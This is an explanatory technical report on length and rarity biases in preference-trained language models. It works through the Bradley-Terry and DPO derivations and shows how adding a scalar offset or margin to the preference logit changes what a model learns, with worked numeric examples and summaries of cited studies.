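# Length and rarity biases in preference-trained language models and scalar corrections to the preference logit

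## What is the preference logit, and what does adding a number to it do?

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between responses. An annotator (a person or another model) reads a prompt and two responses to it and picks the better one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the preferred ones more likely. Before this stage, the model has learned to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and usually to follow instructions. Preference training shapes much of the rest of its behaviour, including the length and vocabulary of its answers.

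Annotators' votes reflect things other than quality. If annotators tend to pick the longer of two answers, a model trained on their votes can learn to write longer answers, whether or not the extra length helps. It can also learn to favor words of a certain rarity if annotators do. A feature is spurious if it correlates with winning but does not itself make a response better. One family of remedies leaves the votes unchanged and adds a number to the preference logit, a quantity inside the training loss, so that the number accounts for the bias and the model's parameters don't have to. It is an open question whether such scalar corrections produce a better model, produce one with a different bias, or only change what counts as bias.

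### From votes to a logit

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a winning response W and a losing response L. The preference stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, used about a million pairs, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Learning from the pairs requires some assumption about how votes come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. Each response y to a prompt x has a score, its reward r(x, y), and the chance that response A beats response B depends on the difference between their rewards:

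P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 1.10 becomes 75% and −1.10 becomes 25%. The preference logit is the number that goes into σ. It equals the logarithm of the odds, so a response that wins three votes out of four has odds of 3 to 1 and a logit of ln 3, or 1.10.

The model's probabilities depend only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 5 to both rewards changes no probability, so the votes cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale. The model also makes a fairly strong assumption about consistency. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that Bradley-Terry logits must sum to zero around any triangle of responses. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the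 time, then A has to beat C 90% of the time. Real votes need not follow this rule, and when they don't, a larger network cannot make the model fit them. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say that people's preferences violate the model in practice. Bradley-Terry is still the standard starting point, and the corrections all build on it.

The older way to use the model has two steps. First, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to output r(x, y). Its loss on a pair is

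−log σ(r(x, W) − r(x, L)),

which is small when the reward model gives the winner a clearly higher score. Second, they use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward responses with high reward. A language model in this role goes by the name of policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Unchecked, the second step would drive the policy toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training:

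maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the reference policy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the responses that π produces. The number β weights the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps π closer to π₀, where it started.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. Take one prompt and suppose the reward is known. The objective is then the average, over responses drawn from π, of

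r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Now define a new distribution q by taking the reference policy and reweighting every response by its reward:

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The term Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses y. It is there to make the probabilities add up to one. Substituting q into the objective turns it into

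β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, q).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the best policy.

This does not help much on its own, because nobody can sum over every possible response to compute Z(x). The trick is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

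The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of their rewards, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and drops out. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. DPO puts the trainable policy π in the place of q and minimises

loss = −log σ(u), with u = β log(π(W | x) / π₀(W | x)) − β log(π(L | x) / π₀(L | x)).

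In DPO, u is the preference logit. Each of its two terms is an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability of a response to the reference policy's. This implicit reward takes the place of the reward model's score, but no network outputs it directly.

Because a language model produces a response token by token, the probability of the whole response is a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. The implicit reward therefore splits into one term per token:

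implicit reward of y = Σₜ β log(π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)),

where yₜ is the token at position t and y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it. *From r to Q* (2024) derives DPO at this level, treating each token as a separate action. The vote covers only the response as a whole, and nothing in it marks which tokens earned the win. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the token terms during a training run and found that the tokens with the largest terms early on overlapped only partly with those at the end.

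Small changes in each token's probability add up over a response. If training makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more likely than under the reference policy, the sum of the log-ratios is 100 × ln 1.1, or about 9.5. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the implicit reward is about 0.95.

The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference policy, not how likely the response is. A positive u means that the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is higher than it was under the reference policy. The loser may still be more probable, and as Wills and colleagues note, both can lose probability while u rises. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that the winner had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs for their DPO-trained models.

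### What the added number does to a training step

A scalar correction replaces the loss by

loss = −log σ(u + b),

where b is a number attached to the pair. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, show that the derivation above survives this. Their b stands for an annotator's bias, which they add to the reward. It never touches Z(x), so the partition function cancels as before. A bias that multiplied the reward would not pass through so cleanly. The same addition works in the loss of a separate reward model, which matters because, by the textbook's account, reinforcement learning still tends to beat DPO and its relatives in practice.

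Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters lowers the loss fastest. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). For plain DPO a pair therefore pushes the parameters along

β × σ(−u) × [gradient of log π(W | x) − gradient of log π(L | x)].

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, which raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The factor σ(−u) weights the update by one minus the probability that the current model gives to the actual vote, so pairs that the model already predicts well count for little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight could make the model degenerate.

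The correction changes the weight to σ(−u − b) and leaves the bracket the same. A scalar correction can therefore change how strongly a single pair pushes the model, but not the direction of the push.

Training starts from the reference policy, where every log-ratio is zero, so u = 0 for every pair. Without an offset, each pair's weight is 0.50. With b = 1, the weight falls to 0.27 because the offset already accounts for part of the win, leaving less for the model to learn. With b = −1, it rises to 0.73, almost 1.5 times the weight in plain DPO, because a response that wins despite the bias gives stronger evidence of quality.

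### Feature offsets and target margins

Two quite different things fit the formula −log σ(u + b), and the literature's vocabulary does not keep them apart.

A feature offset depends on how the two responses differ in a named feature. In the simplest version, b = +c if only the winner has the feature, b = −c if only the loser has it, and b = 0 if the responses do not differ. A target margin is b = −m, with m positive, whichever response won, so the winner must lead by an extra m before the loss gets small.

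Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use "offset" to mean what this report calls a target margin. Their margin grows with how much better the winner scored. Meng and colleagues use a constant margin and note in a footnote that it is known as home advantage in Bradley-Terry models. That name suits a feature offset better, because the home team has its advantage whether it wins or loses.

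Suppose two responses to the same prompt are equally good, but one is longer. Many annotators vote on them, and the longer one wins 75% of the time. Let g be the learned gap, the implicit reward of the longer response minus that of the shorter. Then u = g when the longer response wins, and u = −g when the shorter one wins. Since the responses are equally good, g should be 0.

For plain DPO the expected loss is

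−0.75 log σ(g) − 0.25 log σ(−g).

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives 0.75 σ(−g) = 0.25 σ(g). The ratio σ(g)/σ(−g) equals e^g, so e^g = 3 and g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Wills and colleagues state the general result that the logistic loss is minimized at the log-odds of the votes. DPO reproduces the vote share, and in this example the entire learned gap is length bias.

Now add a feature offset of 1.10 on the longer side. The logit is g + 1.10 when the longer response wins and −g − 1.10 when the shorter one does, so the expected loss is

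−0.75 log σ(g + 1.10) − 0.25 log σ(−g − 1.10).

This is the same function as before, with g + 1.10 replacing g. Its minimum is at g + 1.10 = ln 3, which leaves g = 0. But an offset of 0.5 would leave g at 0.60, and an offset of 2 would leave it at −0.90, a learned preference for the shorter response that is as unwarranted as the original preference.

With a target margin of 1 the expected loss is

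−0.75 log σ(g − 1) − 0.25 log σ(−g − 1).

The margin now enters both terms with the same sign, so no substitution removes it. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.75 σ(1 − g) = 0.25 σ(1 + g). With z = e^g, this becomes z² − 2ez − 3 = 0, whose positive solution is z = e + √(e² + 3) = 5.94. Then g = ln 5.94, or about 1.78, so the margin has increased the length bias by more than half.

The same pattern already appears in the first training step. The net push toward the longer response equals its share of the votes times the weight when it wins, minus the shorter response's share times the weight when the shorter response wins.

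| Loss | b if the longer wins | b if the shorter wins | Weights at the start | Net push toward the longer | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Feature offset of 1.10 | +1.10 | −1.10 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Target margin of 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.73 and 0.73 | 0.37 | 1.78 |

The feature offset gives the longer response's three wins the same total weight as the shorter response's single win. The target margin scales up both sides equally, so any imbalance in the votes grows with the margin. If the votes had split evenly, the margin would have left the gap at 0.

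With a feature offset, the corrected formula still describes how people vote. The probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one, and the formula is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in which annotators see a slightly inflated reward for the longer response. With a positive target margin, the probabilities add up to less than one. For example, if the margin is 1 and the gap is 0, each response "wins" with probability 0.27, which leaves 0.46. Amini and colleagues explain the remainder by adding random (Gumbel) noise to both rewards. σ(u − m) is then the probability that the winner comes out ahead by more than m, and 0.46 is the probability that neither response does.

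Target margins are the wrong tool for removing a bias, but they can still serve their purpose, which is to separate winners from losers more firmly. Meng and colleagues found that as they raised the margin, the quality of the generated text first improved and then got worse. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's chat models, describes a similar trade-off in reward-model training, where a margin tied to the annotators' ratings improved accuracy on clearly separable pairs but also pushed the reward scores toward the extremes.

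### From the worked case to a trained model

The gap of 1.10, or ln 3, is in units of reward, and the policy's log-odds shift by the gap divided by β. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter by 3 to the power of 10, about 59,000, compared with the reference policy. With the target margin, the factor is about 55 million. Spread over a 100-token response, a factor of 59,000 amounts to making each token roughly 12% more likely. Training moves the policy toward these values, but real runs can stop well short of them. Ferrara and colleagues introduced a bias of about 1.0 into simulated votes on responses signed with men's or women's names. At β = 0.1, a full fit would have shifted the log-odds of a woman's name by about 10. In their smaller model, DPO moved the probability from 0.50 to 0.96, a log-odds shift of about 3.3.

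The worked case also assumes many votes on the same pair, whereas preference datasets commonly hold one. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that a single vote looks like a 100% preference, so the best-fitting reward gap is infinite and DPO overfits whatever the value of β. A feature offset does not prevent this, because −log σ(u + b) keeps falling as u grows for any finite b. On an isolated pair, the offset just slows the growth of u. It can balance wins against losses only because the model shares its parameters across pairs. Thousands of pairs that differ in length, with the longer response winning some and losing others, take the place of repeated votes on one pair.

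The offset b is used only during training. It belongs to a pair of responses, while a model answering a user samples one response from π without using b. Ferrara and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work on text classifiers, in which researchers trained a separate term on a known dataset bias alongside the main model and discarded it at test time. To predict annotators' votes, one has to add the offset back. In the worked case, the corrected model predicts that the longer response wins 75% of the time with the offset, as plain DPO does, and 50% without it. The two methods fit the votes equally well but yield different policies, so choosing between them requires something besides the fit, such as the stipulation here that the two responses were equally good.

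## Why does preference training pick up spurious features, and length above all?

If two responses are equally good, any learned preference for the longer one is bias. In most training pairs, however, quality and length are harder to separate. The longer response may also be better, and training then splits the credit for its win between quality and length.

### How DPO splits the credit

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, solve this problem for a very simple kind of policy. A list of numbers, the features, describes each response. Some features determine how good the response is, and the others are spurious. The policy is log-linear, which means that the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Let d be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let θ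 be the change in the weights since training began. The prompt terms cancel, and the preference logit is

u = β θ·d,

where θ·d multiplies each weight by its feature difference and adds up the results. For such a policy, DPO is just logistic regression on feature differences.

Each pair pushes θ along d with weight σ(−u), and training settles when the pushes average out to zero. That condition has no neat solution, because σ is curved. Moya and colleagues therefore replace σ(−u) with the straight line 1/2 − u/4, which is off by less than 0.02 while u lies between −1 and 1. The average push is then

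(β/2) μ − (β²/4) Σθ,

where μ is the average of d and Σ is the matrix of average products of its entries. The push vanishes when

Σθ = (2/β) μ.

The votes enter this equation only through μ, which measures how far winners exceed losers in each feature. Σ would be the same if every vote had gone the other way, because swapping winner and loser flips the sign of both factors in every product.

Take two features, quality and length. Scale them so that the differences between responses have variance 1, and let the two differences have a correlation of 0.5 (all of this before anyone votes). Suppose winners lead losers by 0.2 in quality and by m in length, on average. The equation becomes

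quality weight + 0.5 × length weight = 0.4/β,

0.5 × quality weight + length weight = 2m/β,

and its solution for length is

length weight = (2/β) × (m − 0.1) / 0.75.

Both of the paper's channels appear here. The first, m, is the mean spurious bias, which means that winners have more of the feature than losers on average. The second, 0.1, is the leakage from correlation, calculated as 0.5 times the quality lead of 0.2.

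| Winners' lead in length (m) | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53/β | −0.27/β |
| 0.1 | 0.40/β | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.27/β | 0.27/β |

With a lead of 0.2, the model gives length as much weight as quality. In the top row, winners are no longer than losers, yet the model still learns to prefer short answers. Better responses tend to be longer in this example, so winners should have been 0.1 longer than losers. Because they weren't, the best fit counts length against a response. Moya and colleagues describe leakage as weight meant for quality that ends up on the spurious feature, and here that weight is negative.

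### Unbiased votes are the exception to the theorem

The paper's main theorem is that the learned weight on a spurious feature is "generically" nonzero if winners and losers differ in that feature on average, or if the feature correlates with quality. "Generically" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. For example, a randomly drawn m would have zero chance of being exactly 0.1.

But m isn't random when it comes from votes. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and care only about quality, so that a response ahead by q in quality wins with probability σ(wq) for some constant w. For small logits this is about 1/2 + wq/4. Averaged over pairs, winners then lead by w/2 in quality and by 0.5 × w/2 in length. The lead in length is exactly half the lead in quality, for example 0.1 when the quality lead is 0.2, so even unbiased votes produce the exception.

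This result holds without the straight-line approximation. A weight of w/β on quality and 0 on length matches the vote probabilities perfectly, so it also minimizes the exact loss. But the result requires the features to include everything the annotators care about. Moya and colleagues assume that changing only the spurious features leaves human preferences unchanged, which fairly describes this annotator. So I don't think the theorem shows that DPO learns to favor length from unbiased votes.

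 The open question is what pushes real data off the exception.

One reason is that a model that stops training early keeps some of the weight it put on length at the start. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, the votes depended only on the causal features, which correlated with the spurious ones. The spurious weights rose at first, then drifted back down, but were still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. The early rise is expected because the first step follows μ, which in the example above pushes length half as hard as quality. Moya and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to logits that had grown too large for the linear approximation, though an unfinished run would look much the same.

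Annotators may also like length for its own sake, in which case the bias is in their votes. The bottom row of the table shows what an annotator who values length and quality equally would produce.

A less obvious possibility is that the model detects quality poorly. It is harder to tell whether a legal argument holds up than to measure its length. If the model in the example had access only to length, training on unbiased votes would give length a weight of 0.2/β, half of what quality should have received. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Nobody has a complete list of what makes an answer good, so some of this bias is probably always present. It also makes scalar corrections harder to interpret. A feature offset represents a term in the annotators' own preference logit when they like length, but not when their votes are unbiased and the model lacks information about quality.

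### Why more of the same data does not help

More pairs give better estimates of μ and Σ, but they don't change the solution of the equation. Moya and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall on new data into an estimation term, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, and a shift term, which doesn't shrink at all. To first order, the spurious weight changes the objective on new data by

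(β/2) × length weight × (m′ − m),

where m′ is the winners' lead in length on the new data. If length goes along with winning just as it did in training, the spurious weight does no harm. The harm comes when that relation weakens or reverses.

The paper's experiments with larger models are consistent with this. A small neural network's accuracy on pairs with the spurious correlation reversed stayed near 25% as the training set grew. A language model trained with DPO to choose between hotels did better but had the same problem. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as building age and lobby size merely correlated with quality. The model chose correctly in 92% of pairs like those in training, 74% of pairs without the correlation, and 64% of pairs with it reversed. All these preferences are synthetic, and the results don't show which of the causes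 above was at work. A different kind of data can help, such as pairs of equal quality with a randomly chosen winner.

### Votes for longer answers

In datasets of human votes, winning responses are only slightly longer than losing ones. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public set of about 160,000 training pairs of dialogue responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that its winners were about three words longer on average, and that most pairs differed very little in length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reported average lengths of 79.6 tokens for winners and 75.7 for losers in the same dataset, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit post summaries.

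Other sources of votes show the same tendency. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning clinical answers were systematically longer, even where they were no better on safety-critical criteria. AI judges, which supply many of the votes in current datasets, can show it more strongly. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens per response.

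None of this evidence separates a preference for length from a preference for what the extra text contains. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate them by rewriting responses. A language model exaggerated one of five features in a response (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness), then rewrote the result into a plain version, so that both texts carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models and AI judges preferred the verbose version 60.1% of the time. Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for the human judges and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

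People mildly disliked the exaggerated features, but the reward models scored them higher. Annotators' taste alone doesn't explain this gap well. It looks more like the omitted-variable case, in which a model relies on length because length went along with quality in its training data. But the people in the study did not cast the votes that trained the reward models, and a difference in taste between the two groups could produce the same gap. The reward models' bias also matters for later training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback dramatically amplifies a slight length skew in the data.

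### Pairs from two different generators

Length can predict which response wins even if nobody likes long answers. Developers often take the two responses in a pair from different language models, so if the model that wins more often also tends to write longer responses, length will correlate with winning. In the extreme case, a larger model writes every winner and a smaller model from the same family writes every loser, with no judge. The delta learning hypothesis, proposed in 2025, holds that this is enough to produce useful preference data.

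Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show what can go wrong. Suppose a feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a fraction p of the larger model's responses and a fraction r of the smaller model's. Someone who sees only this feature can then guess the winner with accuracy

1/2 + |p − r|/2.

If one model uses lists in 80% of its responses and the other in 40%, lists alone can identify which model wrote which response in 70% of pairs, with random guesses when both or neither response has a list. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't shrink the gap. If the larger model uses more lists in maths and fewer in coding, the two gaps may cancel in the overall average, but a model that takes the prompt as input can still exploit both.

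For the experiments, the researchers started from the prompts of a preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The original responses came from many models, with an AI judge ranking them. The researchers generated new responses from fixed pairs of models and trained six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the original and the new data. The lengths differed enormously between pairs of generators:

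| Who wrote the winners and losers | Winner longer | Median lead in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by an AI judge | 55.25% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | 81.66% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 81.49% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 86.96% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B and 1B | 47.72% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and 1B | 43.84% | −8 |

A model whose only input was which response is longer would learn a gap of about ln(0.8166/0.1834) = 1.49 from the first Qwen pair and about 0.21 from the judged data.

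Training on the single pairs made the models better at predicting which response had won, but not better at the tasks. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.80% on average over four benchmarks when trained on the original data and lost 0.14% when trained on the single pairs. Yet the single-pair labels were easier to fit, with reward accuracy (the share of training pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the winner above the loser) about 27% higher than on the original data.

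Length can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo pairs had almost no length gap and still gave poor results. The loss in these experiments also divided each implicit reward by the number of tokens, which should have weakened the pull of length. Formatting is another suspect. On grade-school maths problems, a simple classifier that saw features such as bold type and hash marks, but not length, separated winners from losers with an AUROC of 83% for one pair of generators and 100% for another. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random winner above a random loser, so guessing gives 50%.)

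Curci and colleagues did not remove these features and retrain, so the evidence linking them to the poor results is indirect. They also tried a mixture of nine generators, still without a judge. The average gain rose for three of the four models they trained, from 0.82% to 2.00% for Gemma 2 2B, but it stayed well below the gain from the judged data. Generator habits seem to explain part of the problem, but a good deal of it remains unexplained.

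### A score that adds up over tokens

DPO's implicit reward also depends on length, because it is a sum with one term per token. In 2024, Lu, Li and colleagues argued in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this dependence causes verbosity separately from any bias in the votes. Surprisal, the negative log-probability under the reference policy, is also a sum over tokens, so longer responses tend to be rarer by this measure.

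Suppose the winner has 300 tokens and the loser 200, and training has made every token in both 5% more likely. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 1.46 and 0.98, so u is 0.49 only because the responses differ in length. If the shorter response had won, u would be −0.49. Lu and colleagues call the reward overestimated in the first case and underestimated in the second, and they conclude that pairs with long winners contribute more to training.

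That last step is shaky, because an overestimated reward lowers the pair's weight, here to 0.38 when the winner is long, against 0.62 when it is short. The gradient that this weight multiplies does grow with length, since it sums over more of the winner's tokens. If training has made the tokens of both responses less likely, as can happen under DPO, the long winner's reward is underestimated instead.

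The experiment is more convincing than the argument. The researchers took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, an AI-rated dataset. The preferred response was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. They trained Tülu 2 13B on each set. Before this training, the model averaged 49.69 on five benchmarks. Their remedy, SamPO, randomly samples tokens from the longer response so that the sums for both responses have the same number of terms.

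| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Winner always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Winner always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |

When the shorter response always won, ordinary DPO severely degraded the model, and its score for following instructions fell to 6.00. SamPO used the same preference labels and avoided the collapse, so the way the loss counts tokens matters. How much it matters in ordinary data is harder to tell, because length perfectly predicts the winner in both of these datasets.

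The sum over tokens also helps explain how a slight preference for longer responses in the votes can produce much longer answers. In HH-RLHF, preferred responses are on average 3.9 tokens longer than rejected ones, and lengths have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, their mean squared difference is about 10,900. With length as the only feature and β = 0.1, the equilibrium equation gives a weight of 20 × 3.9/10,900, or 0.0072 per token. For two responses that differ by 74 tokens, this moves the preference logit by only 0.05. But the policy multiplies the probability of a response of T tokens by e^(0.0072T). If the reference policy averages 78 tokens and is equally likely to stop after each one, the new average is about 170. The assumptions are crude, but Park and colleagues observed a similar increase, with answers about twice as long as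 those in the data.

Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset. On responses that the trained models generated, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance, even for models trained with a length correction. They conclude that the models exploit errors in the implicit reward outside the range of the training data.

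Some of this correlation would appear even without such errors. A model's own samples consist largely of tokens that training has made more likely, so each new token adds to the implicit reward on average (by β times a KL divergence, which is never negative), and longer samples accumulate more reward. The 30% to 46% therefore does not measure learned length bias alone, but it does mean that a test on fixed pairs can give reassuring results even when the model's own answers have become much longer.

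### When longer answers are better

Length is not always a spurious feature. A request for a two-week itinerary needs a longer answer than a request for the capital of Peru. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models go wrong by treating longer responses as universally preferred, and they propose a correction that adapts to the case. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, their results show that two less adaptive methods, balancing the lengths in the data and giving the reward model a separate output for length, reduced the correlation between reward and length. But both methods also made the reward model less accurate at predicting votes overall, and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response.

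The top row of the two-feature table suggests why. If quality and length really are correlated, forcing winners and losers to have the same average length gives length a negative weight. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also reports that attempts to remove length bias often overcorrect and hurt performance.

The evidence from Bu and colleagues is limited because it uses annotators' votes as the standard. A model that picks the shorter response where annotators preferred the longer one counts as failing, whether or not the annotators were right. Oprea and Bâra's result has the same limitation. Adding length to a text-based reward model raised its accuracy on HH-RLHF votes from 72% to 75%, which shows that length helps predict votes but gives little evidence of why.

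A better test holds quality fixed by some other means. *One Bias After Another* uses grade-school maths questions, because a correct answer can be very short or hundreds of words long. Its goal is that verbosity alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer, which is a weaker requirement than indifference to length everywhere. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. It finds that current methods often fail to distinguish length from informativeness, and it trains reward models on pairs that vary either content or length while holding the other fixed.

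So the rate at which longer responses win is a poor guide to how large a scalar correction's offset should be. In the two-feature example with unbiased votes, winners are longer than losers by 0.1, but the right offset is zero.

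## Does preference training favour rare words or common ones?

The answer depends on how a study measures rarity. Preference-trained models mostly write text that is easier to predict than what they wrote before that training, but they also overuse words that people seldom write, such as "delve" and "nuanced". These findings are compatible because they measure different kinds of rarity.

### What counts as rare

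The simplest measure of a word's rarity is its corpus frequency, the share of a body of text that the word makes up. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. "Delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words in 2020 and 8.50 times per million in 2024.

Surprisal measures rarity in context. "America" makes up a tiny share of English text, but after "the United States of" a language model gives it a probability near 1, so its surprisal there is close to 0. "The" is common, but its surprisal is high right after another "the".

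Overuse compares how often a model writes a word with how often people do. An overused word can have a low corpus frequency and still be exactly what a chat model expects. Juzek and Ward gave the same abstracts to two versions of Llama 2, one before and one after instruction tuning and preference training. On their entropy-based measure of surprise, abstracts written by ChatGPT scored 1.63 for the base model and 0.89 for the chat model. Human abstracts scored 1.62 and 1.05. The base model found the two kinds of text about equally surprising, while the chat model found the ChatGPT text, with all its delving, more predictable. (Other habits of AI-written text could have caused this too.)

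### How much a token can add to the preference logit

The trained model's probability for a token can't exceed 1, so the token's log-ratio in DPO's implicit reward can't exceed its surprisal under the reference model. Before multiplication by β, a token with a reference probability of 0.5 can add at most ln 2, or 0.69, to the reward, while one with a reference probability of 0.001 can add up to 6.9. The log-ratio has no lower limit, because the trained model's probability can get arbitrarily close to zero.

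A winning response therefore can't gain much reward from tokens to which the reference policy already gave high probability. The gradient is also smaller for these tokens. If a token has probability p, raising the network's raw score for it raises its log-probability at a rate of 1 − p, which is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.95 and almost 1 for a token with probability 0.001. But the same rate applies, with the opposite sign, to the losing response's tokens. Rare tokens can move further in either direction, depending on the preference votes, so the ceiling on log-probability alone doesn't make DPO favor rare words.

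The missing floor has a more visible effect, since training can always increase u by making the loser less likely. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO lowered token probabilities in general and changed a small portion of them drastically. A log-ratio of −10, for example, means a token has become about 22,000 times less likely. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-response marker fell the most. This token is common, and a model that gives it less probability writes longer answers. Outputs did generally get longer as Liu and colleagues reduced β.

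Summing the token terms also mixes rarity with length. The ceiling for a whole response is its total surprisal, which equals its length times its mean surprisal per token. A 300-token response that averages 1.5 nats per token (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms) has a total of 450, and a 200-token response that averages 2.0 has a total of 400, so the longer response is rarer in total but more predictable per token. With β at 0.1, the ceilings on their implicit rewards are 45 and 40. Making all 300 tokens 10% more likely yields a reward of only 2.9, so a response is likely to stay far below its ceiling, which matters for single tokens but hardly ever for whole responses.

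### The reference term already corrects for rarity

Write S(y) for the total surprisal of a response, −log π₀(y | x). DPO's preference logit then becomes

u = β log π(W | x) − β log π(L | x) + β (S(W) − S(L)).

The last term doesn't depend on the model being trained. It is a feature offset, with total surprisal as the feature and β as its coefficient. Compared with a loss that has no reference policy and uses log-probability as the reward, DPO shifts the logit in favour of the rarer response, so the model has less to learn when that response is preferred.

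Removing the reference term changes the policy that training favours. If two responses split the votes evenly, the DPO loss is minimised when their odds are the same as under the reference policy, whereas a loss without the reference term is minimised when the two are equally likely, however improbable one of them was before training. Liu and colleagues prove that dropping the term amounts to replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability widely.

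Long responses have low total probability, so this change can benefit them most. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with Mistral 7B, the average output length was 205 before preference training, 359 after DPO and 744 after training without the reference term. The last model scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers with a baseline's, while the DPO model scored 16.25. The two methods also differed in β, because each used its own best value, 0.01 for DPO and 100 for training without the reference term. SimPO also drops the reference policy but averages the log-probabilities over tokens.

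In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO's reference term reduces a pair's weight too early when the winner is the rarer response. Suppose the winner's log-probability is 3 below the loser's under the reference policy, and training has narrowed the gap to 1. With β = 1, DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.12, although the loser is still more likely under the model. Without the reference term, the weight would be 0.73. Even with a SimPO-trained model as the reference policy, the winner was the less likely response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

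I'm not sure this is a defect. The objective behind DPO trades reward against distance from the reference policy, so a slightly better but much rarer response should stay less likely. A long winner will also usually be less likely than a short loser because it has more tokens. Yuan and colleagues base their case on the fact that a deployed model samples from its own probabilities, not from the ratio to a reference.

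The HyPO method removes the reference term when the preferred response is the rarer one and keeps it otherwise. The table shows the effect on two equally good responses with evenly split votes, where one is about 20 times less likely than the other under the reference policy (a surprisal difference of 3). h is the trained model's log-odds of the rarer response over the more common one, and β = 1.

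| Loss | Logit if the rarer wins | Logit if the more common wins | Learned h | Odds of the more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | h + 3 | −h − 3 | −3 | 20 to 1 |
| HyPO | h | −h − 3 | −1.5 | 4.5 to 1 |
| No reference term | h | −h | 0 | 1 to 1 |

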